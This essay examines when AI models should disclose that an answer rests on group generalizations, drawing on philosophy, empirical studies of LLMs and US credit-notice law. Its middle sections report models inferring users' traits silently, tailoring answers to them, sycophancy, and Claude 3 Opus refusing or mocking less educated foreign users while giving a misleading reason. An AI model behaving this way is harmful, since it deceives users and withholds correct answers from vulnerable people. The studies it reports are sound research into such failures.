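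Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson's account makes the group incidental, because treating people as inanimate objects also ignores their autonomy without treating them as members of any group. Similarly, someone who wrongly locks up another person violates that person's autonomy without obviously disregarding their individuality. Munch and Knudsen propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, whose actions come from their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Women as a group have no shared intentions, so judging someone only as a woman ignores her agency. But some groups, such as committees, can act, and it can be right to judge their members partly by what the group decided. Although this account does not deal with disclosure, one could infer from it that a duty to disclose would apply to generalisations based on sex, age or neighbourhood but not necessarily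 to those based on membership of an organisation that acted as a group.

All three accounts share a weakness as arguments for disclosure. They are about how people should be judged, and disclosure does not change how someone was judged. If Parker wrote to Muhammad to explain that he had rejected him because of his name, Parker would still not have read the CV. The accounts directly support looking at the evidence, and they support disclosure only as a way for people to find out that they have a complaint.

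### Exceptions and beliefs that wrong people

In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss holds that people who form beliefs about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. She connects this duty to knowledge, which requires being able to rule out the alternatives that matter. If morality requires an employer to consider that a particular woman may be an exception, that possibility matters, and a statistic about women can't rule it out. The employer therefore doesn't know that what the statistic suggests about her is true. Moss uses the same reasoning to explain why statistics alone do not prove a case in court.

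Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this moral duty and should be rejected. The duty needs a limit that specifies which exceptions deserve attention, because almost any belief about a person could be wrong if the person is unusual in some way, and an eyewitness could also be mistaken.

Moss's view concerns what people should consider, which they could do silently. But if an assistant gives its conclusion to a user, the user can consider a possible exception only if they know about it. This suggests, though Moss does not draw this conclusion, that a disclosure should name the exception, as in "This figure could be too low if you have diabetes." Saying only that "this figure is based on statistics" leaves the user to guess how they might differ from the average.

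Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, arguing that a belief about someone can wrong them even when the evidence supports it. Basu's example is Spencer, a waiter who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners, and so believes that the Black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that Spencer has read the evidence correctly and feels no ill will.

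Most explanations of what Spencer does wrong then fail. If the wrong lay only in giving worse service, he would do no wrong by holding the belief and serving everyone equally. If it lay in hatred or in believing something false, he would be innocent, because the example assumes that he hates no one and that his belief is true. Basu concludes that we should take seriously the idea that the belief itself wrongs the diner. Another objection is that people can't choose their beliefs and so can't owe it to anyone to avoid them. Basu answers that Spencer's wrongdoing is more intuitive than the principle that wronging someone requires voluntary control. But Basu asks readers to accept from the start that Spencer does something wrong, so the argument has little force for anyone who thinks his belief is merely unpleasant.

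*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* takes the opposite side ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). It separates the belief from things around it that may wrong a person, including the attitude that led to the belief, expressing it, and acting on it.

Expression matters here because a disclosure expresses the generalization. Telling the diner "I expected a bad tip because you are Black" would reveal a wrong without undoing it if Basu is right, and might be the first wrong Spencer commits if the critics are right. Neither view gives a reason to think disclosure makes such a belief acceptable. One can also infer, though Basu does not discuss it, that an assistant's user matters as much as the assistant, because an employer who reads a language model's ranking will form beliefs about Danielle whether or not the model has any.

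### What people can demand from those who judge them

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's strong interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence an institution's rules, follow them, and challenge mistakes. People can do none of these things if they don't know the rules or the reasons for them. So when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, it owes them an explanation unless providing one would be too burdensome.

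Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and would have done nothing with the same information. Similarly, applicants who learn that they were rejected because of their credit score are unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. A useful disclosure would have to include what the proxy stood for and why the employer thought it relevant.

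Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people a plain description of their rules and the reasons for them, information about what generally leads to the outcome people want, and free expert help, but usually not an explanation of how they reached each decision. This is less burdensome than explaining every decision, but it would miss the problem in the hiring case. The employer's rule is to rank applicants by experience and references, so a description of it would leave out the effect of Danielle's name.

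For cases like Danielle's, Vredenburgh points to US discrimination law, which looks for patterns across many decisions. A common warning sign is an employer hiring one group at no more than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. The employer may then have to justify its procedure. Such a check could expose the problem without telling Danielle anything, but only after the employer had rejected a number of women.

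In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no right to an explanation. They find each version of the right superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than the alternatives at achieving its aims. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

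The hiring case supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because an employer can measure the effect of a name by testing many applications, while a single applicant can't see how her application would have fared under another name. The heart case doesn't depend on whether they are right. An assistant can say "that is the average for men of 58" in one short sentence, and good practice can require this even if the man has no right to it.

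In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what organisations infer from their data, even though these inferences can damage their privacy or reputation and influence important decisions. They propose that an organisation should have to justify a high-risk inference in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the purpose, and that the method is reliable. People should also be able to challenge the inference afterwards, which requires some form of disclosure because they can't challenge an inference they don't know about.

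A group-level generalization is hard to challenge, though. The tenant could refute the guess about her schooling by mentioning her degree, but no fact about the man of 58 would make it false that 3 percent of men his age have a heart attack within ten years. He can only argue that the assistant should have used a different group, so the disclosure must name the one it used.

### Objections to disclosure

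Schauer points out that all evidence relies on generalizations, so a notice that reads only "this answer uses statistical patterns" would be uninformative because it would apply to every answer. This objection doesn't apply to a notice that names a trait and specifies how it changed the answer.

However, a specific notice is more likely to offend or to spread a stereotype. American Express caused anger when it told some customers that it had cut their credit limits partly because other people who used the same shops had a poor record of repaying debts. The wording also matters, because a natural way to explain a woman's lower ranking would be "Women leave this kind of job sooner". Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a statement about a group that gives no number or proportion.

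Zhu's *How should AI talk about us?* (2026) examines how chatbots handle generic statements about social groups. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that such statements reinforce stereotypes and encourage people to see group differences as part of the members' nature. But some of these statements describe real social patterns. Zhu found that ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, was inconsistent in hedging generic statements or refusing to make them. It hedged or refused even when the Statement was well documented, for instance that a woman out alone after dark faces a higher risk of assault. Zhu considers this a moral problem as well as a loss of accuracy, because it can keep important social truths from users.

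A uniform disclaimer would not help users tell a documented pattern from a baseless stereotype, because both would carry the same warning. Zhu compares four approaches, finds significant drawbacks in each, and suggests allowing chatbots to use social generics with clarifications, including how widely each generic applies.

Newer models also tend to reject such sentences. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested twelve models, which accepted that most engineers are male but rejected "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. People also tend to reject generalizations of this kind, but less sharply than the models did. Five of the six smaller models even rejected "Knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. A model that avoids such generalizations might still base a conclusion on group membership without disclosing it.

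A disclosure can avoid generics by giving numbers. Suppose that in an employer's records 22 of 100 women and 18 of 100 men left within a year. "Women leave sooner" is true on average, but a reader could easily miss that 78 of the 100 women stayed. With the figures, the employer can see how small the difference is and how little it shows about Danielle. But giving the figures doesn't remove the insult of judging her by her sex in the first place.

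Disclosure can also reveal a guess that the person would rather not see in writing. The tenant might be hurt to read "I kept this simple because your spelling suggested that you had little schooling". A guess that someone is pregnant, ill or gay could do more damage, particularly if other people can see the screen. The assistant could instead disclose only the effect of the guess, by saying "I have left out some exceptions. Would you like to see them?" The tenant can then get the information she needs, though she does not learn why the assistant left it out.

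An assistant might sometimes be right to act on a guess it would be unwilling to state. If it suspects that a user's partner is violent and may read the conversation, it might sensibly give cautious advice without explaining why. A rule against acting on such guesses would still be good for the tenant, whose schooling has no bearing on the law.

A more ordinary problem is that disclosure makes answers longer. Disclosing four group-level generalizations at 20 words each would lengthen a 150-word answer by more than half. Users would soon skip the disclosures, including the ones that mattered. An assistant can limit the added length by disclosing only what could change the user's decision, and by describing the group once even if several figures depend on it.

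The most serious objection in the hiring case is that disclosure may become an excuse. An employer that has announced "names may affect our rankings" may feel that it has dealt with the problem and keep using the system. Vredenburgh also warns that a simplified explanation of a complex system can give people a false sense of understanding, and that an explanation can't help them overturn a decision unless they have a way to appeal. Supporters of disclosure can answer that it gives applicants and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack, but this evidence only helps if someone can act on it. Whether the system is allowed to use the generalization should therefore be settled first. If it isn't allowed, a disclosure should come with a corrected result.

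### Five rules applied to two requests

The arguments conflict, and the table below shows their practical effect in the words an assistant would use. The 58-year-old man asks for his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and the employer asks where Danielle ranks among the twelve applicants. The wording assumes that the assistant knows how her name affected the ranking, which it often won't. The last row gives an alternative to the five rules.

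| Rule | Answer about heart risk | Answer about Danielle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always disclose | "About 3 percent. That is the average for men of 58." | "Seventh. This ranking draws on patterns among groups of people, including men and women." |
| Disclose when the group was decisive | "About 3 percent. For a woman of 58, I would have given a lower figure." | "Seventh. With a man's name on the same application, I would have put her fourth." |
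| Disclose when the stakes are high | "About 3 percent, but that is only the average for men of 58, so see a doctor before relying on it." | "Seventh, but her sex affected this ranking. Don't use it to choose whom to interview." |
| Disclose on request | "About 3 percent." If he asks why: "That is the average for men of 58." | "Seventh." If the employer asks why: "Partly because of her first name." |
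| Do not use the generalization | "I can't give you a figure based on your age and sex." | "Fifth. I ranked all twelve applications with the names removed." |
| Ask for the missing fact | "Do you know your blood pressure, and do you smoke or have diabetes?" | "Can you send me the same work sample from every applicant?" |

Always disclosing works well for the man, who learns which group the figure describes. But the employer gets a statement that is true of almost any ranking and obscures the fact that Danielle ranked three places lower because of her name.

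The decisiveness rule has the reverse effect. The employer learns exactly what went wrong, but the man learns only that his sex made a difference, not that the assistant knows nothing else about his heart. He could learn even less if he asks whether he needs medication that his doctor prescribes only for risks above 10 percent. The average risk for both men and women of 58 is below that, so his sex does not decide the answer. The assistant could say "no" without disclosing that its answer rests entirely on a group average. A rule based on how heavily the answer relies on the group would require disclosure here.

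Vredenburgh's view that the right to explanation does not apply when little is at stake supports the high-stakes rule, which would spare people a disclosure with every film recommendation. But an assistant can misjudge the stakes, because the question about heart attacks could come from a worried patient or from someone writing a novel. The rule also covers only when to disclose. In the table, the high-stakes answer about Danielle is useful because it includes a specific fact and an instruction, neither of which the rule requires.

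Disclosing on request keeps answers short and suits people who already suspect something. But the man has no reason to ask if he assumes the assistant assessed him personally. Danielle can't ask because she isn't part of the conversation, and an employer who likes the ranking has little incentive to ask on her behalf.

Refusing to use the generalization is right in the employer's case, since Danielle's sex should not affect her place at all, although removing the names may not be enough to ensure that. In the man's case, refusing would discard useful information. Eidelson's account doesn't support doing so, because respecting the man as an individual doesn't require ignoring his age.

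Asking for the missing fact improves the answer, which none of the disclosure rules does by itself. It also fits Lippert-Rasmussen's definition best, because the assistant would be collecting reasonably available information. But the man may not know his blood pressure, and several questions before every answer would be tiresome. The assistant can avoid both problems by answering first: "Among men of 58, about 3 in 100 have a heart attack within ten years. If you tell me your blood pressure and whether you smoke or have diabetes, I can give you a figure for men more like you."

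In hiring, the most obvious missing information about an applicant may be something nobody should ask for. If the assistant had ranked Danielle lower because women in the employer's records left sooner, the individual evidence would include whether she plans to have children, but asking about that would make the discrimination worse. The assistant should ask every applicant for the same evidence of how well they can do the job, discard the first ranking, and tell the employer why: "My earlier ranking put Danielle lower because of her name. Please use this one instead."

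## How assistants infer and use group membership without saying so

An assistant can disclose a generalization only if something alerts it that it is making one. In the tenant's case, nothing does. The assistant guesses at her schooling from her misspellings and gives her a shorter answer, but the guess is not written anywhere in the conversation. Researchers have studied parts of this process, starting with how much people's messages reveal about them.

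### What messages reveal

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. The donors also reported their age, gender and country. People rarely state such traits outright. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, but only 1.5 percent of those gave an age and 0.3 percent a gender. The researchers removed messages that stated these traits and asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer them from the rest.

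The table gives F1 scores averaged across groups, weighted by group size. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it puts someone in that group. XGBoost is a conventional statistical classifier.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | XGBoost | Llama | Median share of the history Llama needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
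| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

Llama barely beat the conventional classifier on age. It did much better on country and gender, and when it was right about them, it usually needed no more than the first 5 percent of the history, the smallest portion the researchers tried. In a subset of 212 Indian participants, Llama scored 0.78 for education level, the trait at issue in the tenant's case, compared with 0.73 when it used the same people's Google searches.

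Llama made its guesses in two ways. One was to use markers that remained in the text, such as Portuguese, which identified the Brazilians. Such markers may explain much of the high score for country, because the filter that removed messages targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The researchers say they used a separate detector for place names only to count disclosures, so city names may have stayed in.

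Llama also relied on stereotypes. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each guess, and the researchers sorted 600 of these passages by theme. Llama associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its guesses, but Llama's errors fit the reasons it gave. It guessed that 165 of the 360 women were men. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and it correctly identified only 53 percent of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.

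Users could easily correct mistakes like these if they knew about them. Suppose a woman in Lahore asks in fluent English how to get her rental deposit back, and the assistant explains American law because it assumes she is American. The answer looks complete, and she may follow it. If it began "I am assuming you rent in the United States", she could correct it in a few words. Her country, unlike her schooling, is relevant to the question, so the assistant has good reason to take it into account and only needs to state its guess.

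Llama made the guesses for the researchers after the conversations had ended, so nobody told the participants about them at the time. The study therefore shows what a model can infer from a conversation when asked, but not whether ChatGPT made the same inferences while it was answering.

Models will also guess a writer's group membership from text that reveals almost nothing about them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions chosen because their wording revealed nothing about the writer, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They told the models to infer the writer's gender, race, social status, education and whether the writer lived in a city. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. The models mostly guessed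 that the writer was male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated. For the cruise question, a model guessed that the writer was a woman because she was planning ahead, and well-off because cruises cost money.

Panda and colleagues count every guess as a failure without checking whether it is accurate. That is too strict if the guess is treated as a base rate, since people who go on cruises probably do have more money than average. The guess matters for disclosure if it changes the answer. The researchers tested this for gender in three models by comparing each model's ordinary answer with one it wrote for a man and one it wrote for a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's.

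The researchers interpret this as silent personalization, but the topic of the question could produce the same pattern. A question about caring for a relative might lead a model both to guess that the user is a woman and to write an answer that resembles its answers to women, even if the guess didn't affect the answer. The test measured how similar the answers were and did not check whether the model told the user about its guess.

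Instructing the models to abstain removed most of the guesses, although some models still guessed that the writer was highly educated. This is an easy fix when someone has asked a system to guess, but it may do little for the tenant, because nobody asked the assistant to guess her schooling.

### What a model represents about its user

An assistant's user model is what it has inferred about the person it is talking to. Some of it may be stored as text, but some may exist only as numbers inside the network, where researchers need special tools to find it.

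When a language model processes a message, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict some property, such as whether the user has a degree. The weights are chosen using labelled examples.

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means treating the probe's weights as a direction and pushing the activations along it while the model writes. If the answer changes, the direction has some influence on what the model does.

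Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, used probes and steering to study why models flatter users and take their side. They first asked models to describe the user. For messages about personal problems and quarrels, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The models also scored each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted objective information or was in the right.

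The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. Given one message with a high score and one with a low score, the probes for the larger model ranked them correctly 81 to 85 percent of the time. When the researchers used steering to strengthen the assumption that a user wanted emotional support or validation, Llama's answers became more validating, and weakening the assumption made them less so. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers more evasive.

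This is better evidence than a probe alone would provide, but it does not show that researchers can read a model's assumptions directly. Many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so a probe on Llama often predicted how a different model had described the user. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the directions may capture features of the language that accompany an assumption rather than the assumption itself. Steering had weaker and less consistent effects on factual questions than on personal advice.

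The nine assumptions are about what the user wants, not the user's age, sex or schooling. They can still rest on a group-level generalization, such as that people who ask "Was I wrong?" usually want reassurance. To check this kind of generalization, the researchers asked crowdworkers what support they would expect in reply to statements written to invite validation. Reassurance or empathy was chosen over information by 94 percent when the statement was addressed to another person, but by only 58 percent when it was addressed to an AI system. The models still gave such messages high scores for seeking validation.

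This looks like a reference class problem. The models learned from conversations between people, and their assumption about what a user wants may be accurate for those conversations, but people want different things from an AI system than from each other. If an assistant wrote "I took you to be looking for reassurance. Would you prefer a blunt opinion?", the user could tell it which class fits.

However, getting a model to state its assumptions can change its answer. In the same study, models that first scored the user on the nine assumptions could become more sycophantic when they answered. An assistant that opened every reply by describing its user might therefore rely more on that description. It could answer first and describe its assumptions afterwards, but the description might then be a plausible reconstruction of the assumptions it had used.

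Only the researchers saw the models' assumptions, which they had asked for. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing the assumptions to users on a panel where users could correct them, but leave open how people would react.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied an assumption much closer to the tenant's case. They examined a model's estimate of its user's competence and whether that estimate depends on the user's group. They averaged the model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They used the resulting direction instead of a trained probe, and a user's expertise score is how far the activations lie along it.

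Steering these models along this internal direction made their answers harder to read, with longer sentences and less common words, and steering the other way made them simpler.

The researchers then took 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations and added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They tested three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. All three gave adults higher expertise scores than children, and two gave college graduates higher scores than people who had never attended college. The results for race and income did not follow one stereotype. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. Adding a relevant occupation narrowed the gaps in two models but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

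The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, though it did change with income. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's outputs can miss biases in its internal representations. The evidence on race and gender is mixed, because the paper's text describes differences in the expertise scores while a caption reports no significant ones.

Even if the internal differences are real, they do not by themselves justify a disclosure. If a user's race shifts the activations but the answer stays the same, race was not a basis for the answer. A system that reported every trait a probe detected would therefore mislead many users about how it had treated them. Probes are more useful for deciding what to test. A developer who finds that a user's schooling changes the expertise score could compare the answers that graduates and non-graduates receive.

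Users in this experiment stated their traits, but they would have had little chance of noticing the effect. The researchers measured reading level, and a person who sees only one answer can't tell that it is simpler than the one someone else would have received.

### How answers change

The tenant's answer was simpler, but it also lost content by leaving out exceptions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, looked for this kind of loss in three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin.

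On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education than when given no user biography, and they were also less accurate for non-native speakers. The drops in accuracy on science questions were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education. Adapting to the user can't justify these drops, because the correct answer to a science question is the same for everyone.

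Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11 percent of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. The researchers read the refusals and found that 44 percent of those to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. When less educated users were from Iran or Russia, the model refused some questions about subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and the September 11 attacks, but answered them for other users.

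Claude told some of these users why. In one refusal, it wrote that it could not answer confidently because the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." Claude disclosed the group basis and named the trait correctly, but the explanation was misleading because it blamed a lack of confidence when the model gave other users the right answer. An accurate version would have been "I know the answer, but I am withholding it because of your background", and an assistant that could write that should answer the question instead. Users who received a wrong answer were even worse off, since they could not tell from a wrong multiple-choice answer that a different biography would have produced the right one.

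The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking about science. The researchers had a model write many of the biographies and acknowledge that these were caricatures. But assistants that remember earlier conversations can build up a similar description without the user writing one.

The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and a rater who knows little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms a misconception. A model could then learn to give such answers to people who seem to know little. If so, nobody decided that less educated users should get worse answers, and the developer would have no record of a rule to disclose.

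The more recent *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* examined whether the model loses the knowledge or only fails to express it. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the same factual questions on behalf of users with 18 different identities. A probe that separated true from false answers was 86 to 87 percent accurate for every identity, while the accuracy of the model's actual answers differed by up to 3.8 percent. Identity therefore seems to affect the model's answers more than what it represents as true.

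The same work proposes a way to keep identity from affecting the content of an answer. A model checks whether each identity term in the question is relevant, removes the irrelevant ones, and answers the cleaned question. It can then adapt the wording to the user if a different style is wanted, and a final check discards the adapted version if its meaning has changed. A high school student and a professor who ask which countries use the euro would get the same list, perhaps in different words. The tenant would get an answer in plain language that still includes every exception.

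Across four benchmarks and three models, the method reduced the differences between identities by an average of 66 percent, though most of the differences were already small. For Llama on the questions about misconceptions, the average deviation from the mean accuracy fell from 0.89 points to 0.15. Accuracy was slightly higher than with no identity given on three of the benchmarks and one point lower on the fourth.

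Simply instructing a model to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable, so developers can't assume that a model will stop using a trait because a prompt forbids it. On a test of general knowledge, the instruction reduced the differences by 73 percent on average, but almost all of that reduction came from one model, and the differences grew slightly for Llama. On a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, the instruction increased the differences by 11 percent.

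The method detects only identities that users state, so it would miss the tenant's misspelled words. It also sometimes misjudges whether an identity is relevant. The model removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changed the question. Such errors were rare, and people agreed with 98.8 percent of 500 rewritten questions, but the method doesn't include a notice to users that a term has been removed. A note such as "I answered this without considering your age" would let users object when their age did matter.

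Advice and opinions are harder to handle because they often have no single correct answer. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT adapts to political views it has inferred. They created one persona with opinions typical of US Republican voters, one with opinions typical of Democratic voters and one with no stated opinions. The first two held opposite views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, but neither named a party. The researchers gave ChatGPT these views through user-written custom instructions and through its memory of earlier conversations. They then started new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects.

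The answers differed along the political lines the researchers expected. Those given to the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while those given to the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers, and answers vary by chance. Still, the pattern illustrates how a generalization can carry over from one subject to another. A user's opinion on guns is individual evidence about their views on guns, but using it to choose what to emphasize on another subject relies on what is usual among people who share that opinion.

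Neither of the study's research questions covered whether ChatGPT told users about the inference. Users can inspect and delete what ChatGPT has saved, but this form of disclosure may not reveal the inference. One saved entry recorded that the user "strongly supports abortion rights" and did not mention a party. A user who read it would find an accurate record of their own opinion, with no hint that it might affect answers on other topics.

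Turning personalization off would not necessarily produce a neutral answer either. When the researchers compared the wording of all the answers, the closest match was between the persona with no opinions and the Democratic persona using custom instructions. An assistant that knows nothing about its user still has to assume a reader, and that reader can resemble one group more than another. Comparing the user's answer with "the standard answer" would hide this, so a disclosure should specify what kind of user the comparison is with, as in "I would have put more weight on local costs if you had supported gun rights."

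### What OpenAI's written rules cover

A developer could instruct its models to disclose assumptions about users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, largely by instructing them directly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an early 2025 version, three of which are relevant here: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", "Express uncertainty" and "Uphold fairness".

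None of these headings refers to the group basis of a conclusion, though the one on assumptions comes close. If an assistant told the woman in Lahore what it had assumed about her country, she would have the disclosure she needs. The heading on uncertainty would help the 58-year-old man less, because "About 3 percent, though this is uncertain" doesn't tell him that the figure is an average for men his age. Fairness mainly concerns whether an assistant should use a trait such as Danielle's sex at all, which disclosure does not settle.

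The instructions on assumptions and uncertainty were also only guidelines. In the order of authority that OpenAI adopted in September 2025, guidelines rank last, below instructions from users and from the developers who build products on the model (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). If a letting agency told its chatbot to give short answers without caveats, that instruction would outrank a guideline about stating assumptions.

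In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. An assistant that told the man "I have not seen your medical records" would be clear about a limit, but he would still need to know which group the 3 percent describes.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models always follow it. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a model states its assumptions. Reading its answers would not be enough, because an answer that relies on an unstated assumption can look the same as one that doesn't.

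## Reasons given for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders are legally required to give reasons when they refuse credit, whereas OpenAI can change at will the guideline on stating assumptions that it wrote for its own models. Congress added the lenders' requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues with an official interpretation.

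Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate report on the 1976 law. The senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and they wanted refused applicants to learn what had counted against them.

The duty to give notice applies to lenders, not to a general-purpose assistant that tells a user she is unlikely to get a loan. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, says that a lender has refused an application if it evaluates a customer's information and tells her it won't approve a loan, even if she was only asking about her chances. This presumably also applies when the lender tells her through its own chatbot.

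### When a lender must send a notice

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* requires lenders to send a notice when they take "adverse action". A lender takes adverse action when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or turns down a request for a higher limit. It need not send a refusal notice if the applicant accepts a counteroffer, or explain a step it takes because the customer has defaulted on that account.

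A change that affects all or substantially all of a class of accounts doesn't count as adverse action. A bank that halved the limit on all its gold cards would therefore not have to give cardholders a reason, even though such a decision takes little account of them as individuals.

The lender must write to the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the lender's decision, its name and address, a statement of the ban on discrimination, the name of the agency that enforces the ban, and the reasons for the decision. Alternatively, the lender can disclose its reasons only on request, as long as the notice tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must then answer within 30 days of her request.

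The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a lender relies on outside information such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB's interpretation, listing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the refusal itself. The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports. It would not normally help Danielle, because her ranking came from her own application.

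### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Regulation B requires the reasons to be "specific" and to include the "principal" ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. An applicant told only that her score was too low learns nothing beyond the refusal itself. The lender has to draw its reasons from the factors that make up the score.

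The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to write "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a loan officer assesses the application after a computer has scored it, the reasons have to come from the stage that the applicant failed.

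A traditional credit score is a sum of points, and the lender refuses anyone below a pass mark. Lenders give each factor a reason code, a short label linked to a stock phrase, and their software prints the phrases for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. The CFPB allows lenders to measure that loss by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants.

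The table shows an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 170 and an applicant called Rosa, who scored 130.

| Factor | Rosa's points | Average of those who just passed | Rosa's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Rosa's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 60 | 63 | 3 | 76 | 16 |
| Card balances | 45 | 50 | 5 | 52 | 7 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 14 |
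| Age of car | 15 | 29 | 14 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 130 | 172 | 42 | 177 | 47 |

Suppose the lender lists two reasons. If it compares Rosa with people who barely passed, it will list her length of residence and the age of her car. If it compares her with all applicants, it will list her payment record and her length of residence. The CFPB accepts both methods, but with the first Rosa would think her payment record was fine, while with the second she would learn that it was one of her two main problems.

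She cannot learn from either list what would have changed the outcome. If her points for residence and car both rose to the average of people who narrowly passed, she would have 164 and the lender would still refuse her. Someone who missed the pass mark by two points might have passed by doing slightly better on any of the four factors. So a principal reason is a factor with a large effect, but not necessarily a decisive one.

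### What a notice can leave out

Rosa got 10 points for length of residence because she had moved recently. Suppose that 12 in 100 of the lender's past borrowers who had lived at their address for less than a year failed to repay, compared with 5 in 100 of those who had stayed for more than five years. The scorecard's designers, who knew nothing about Rosa, gave recent movers fewer points because of this difference.

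Under the CFPB's definition, the designers of a statistically sound scoring system must have compared groups of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants. Every factor in Rosa's score, even her payment record, therefore counts because of how other people with similar answers behaved.

The lender doesn't have to tell Rosa this. The official interpretation lets a lender name a factor without explaining "how or why" it counted against her. The lender can put "length of residence" on the notice instead of "too short a period of residence", so she might not even learn whether she had moved too recently or stayed too long. This is hard to reconcile with what the senators wanted in 1976, when their report gave "short residence in the area" as an example of a reason that refused applicants would benefit from knowing.

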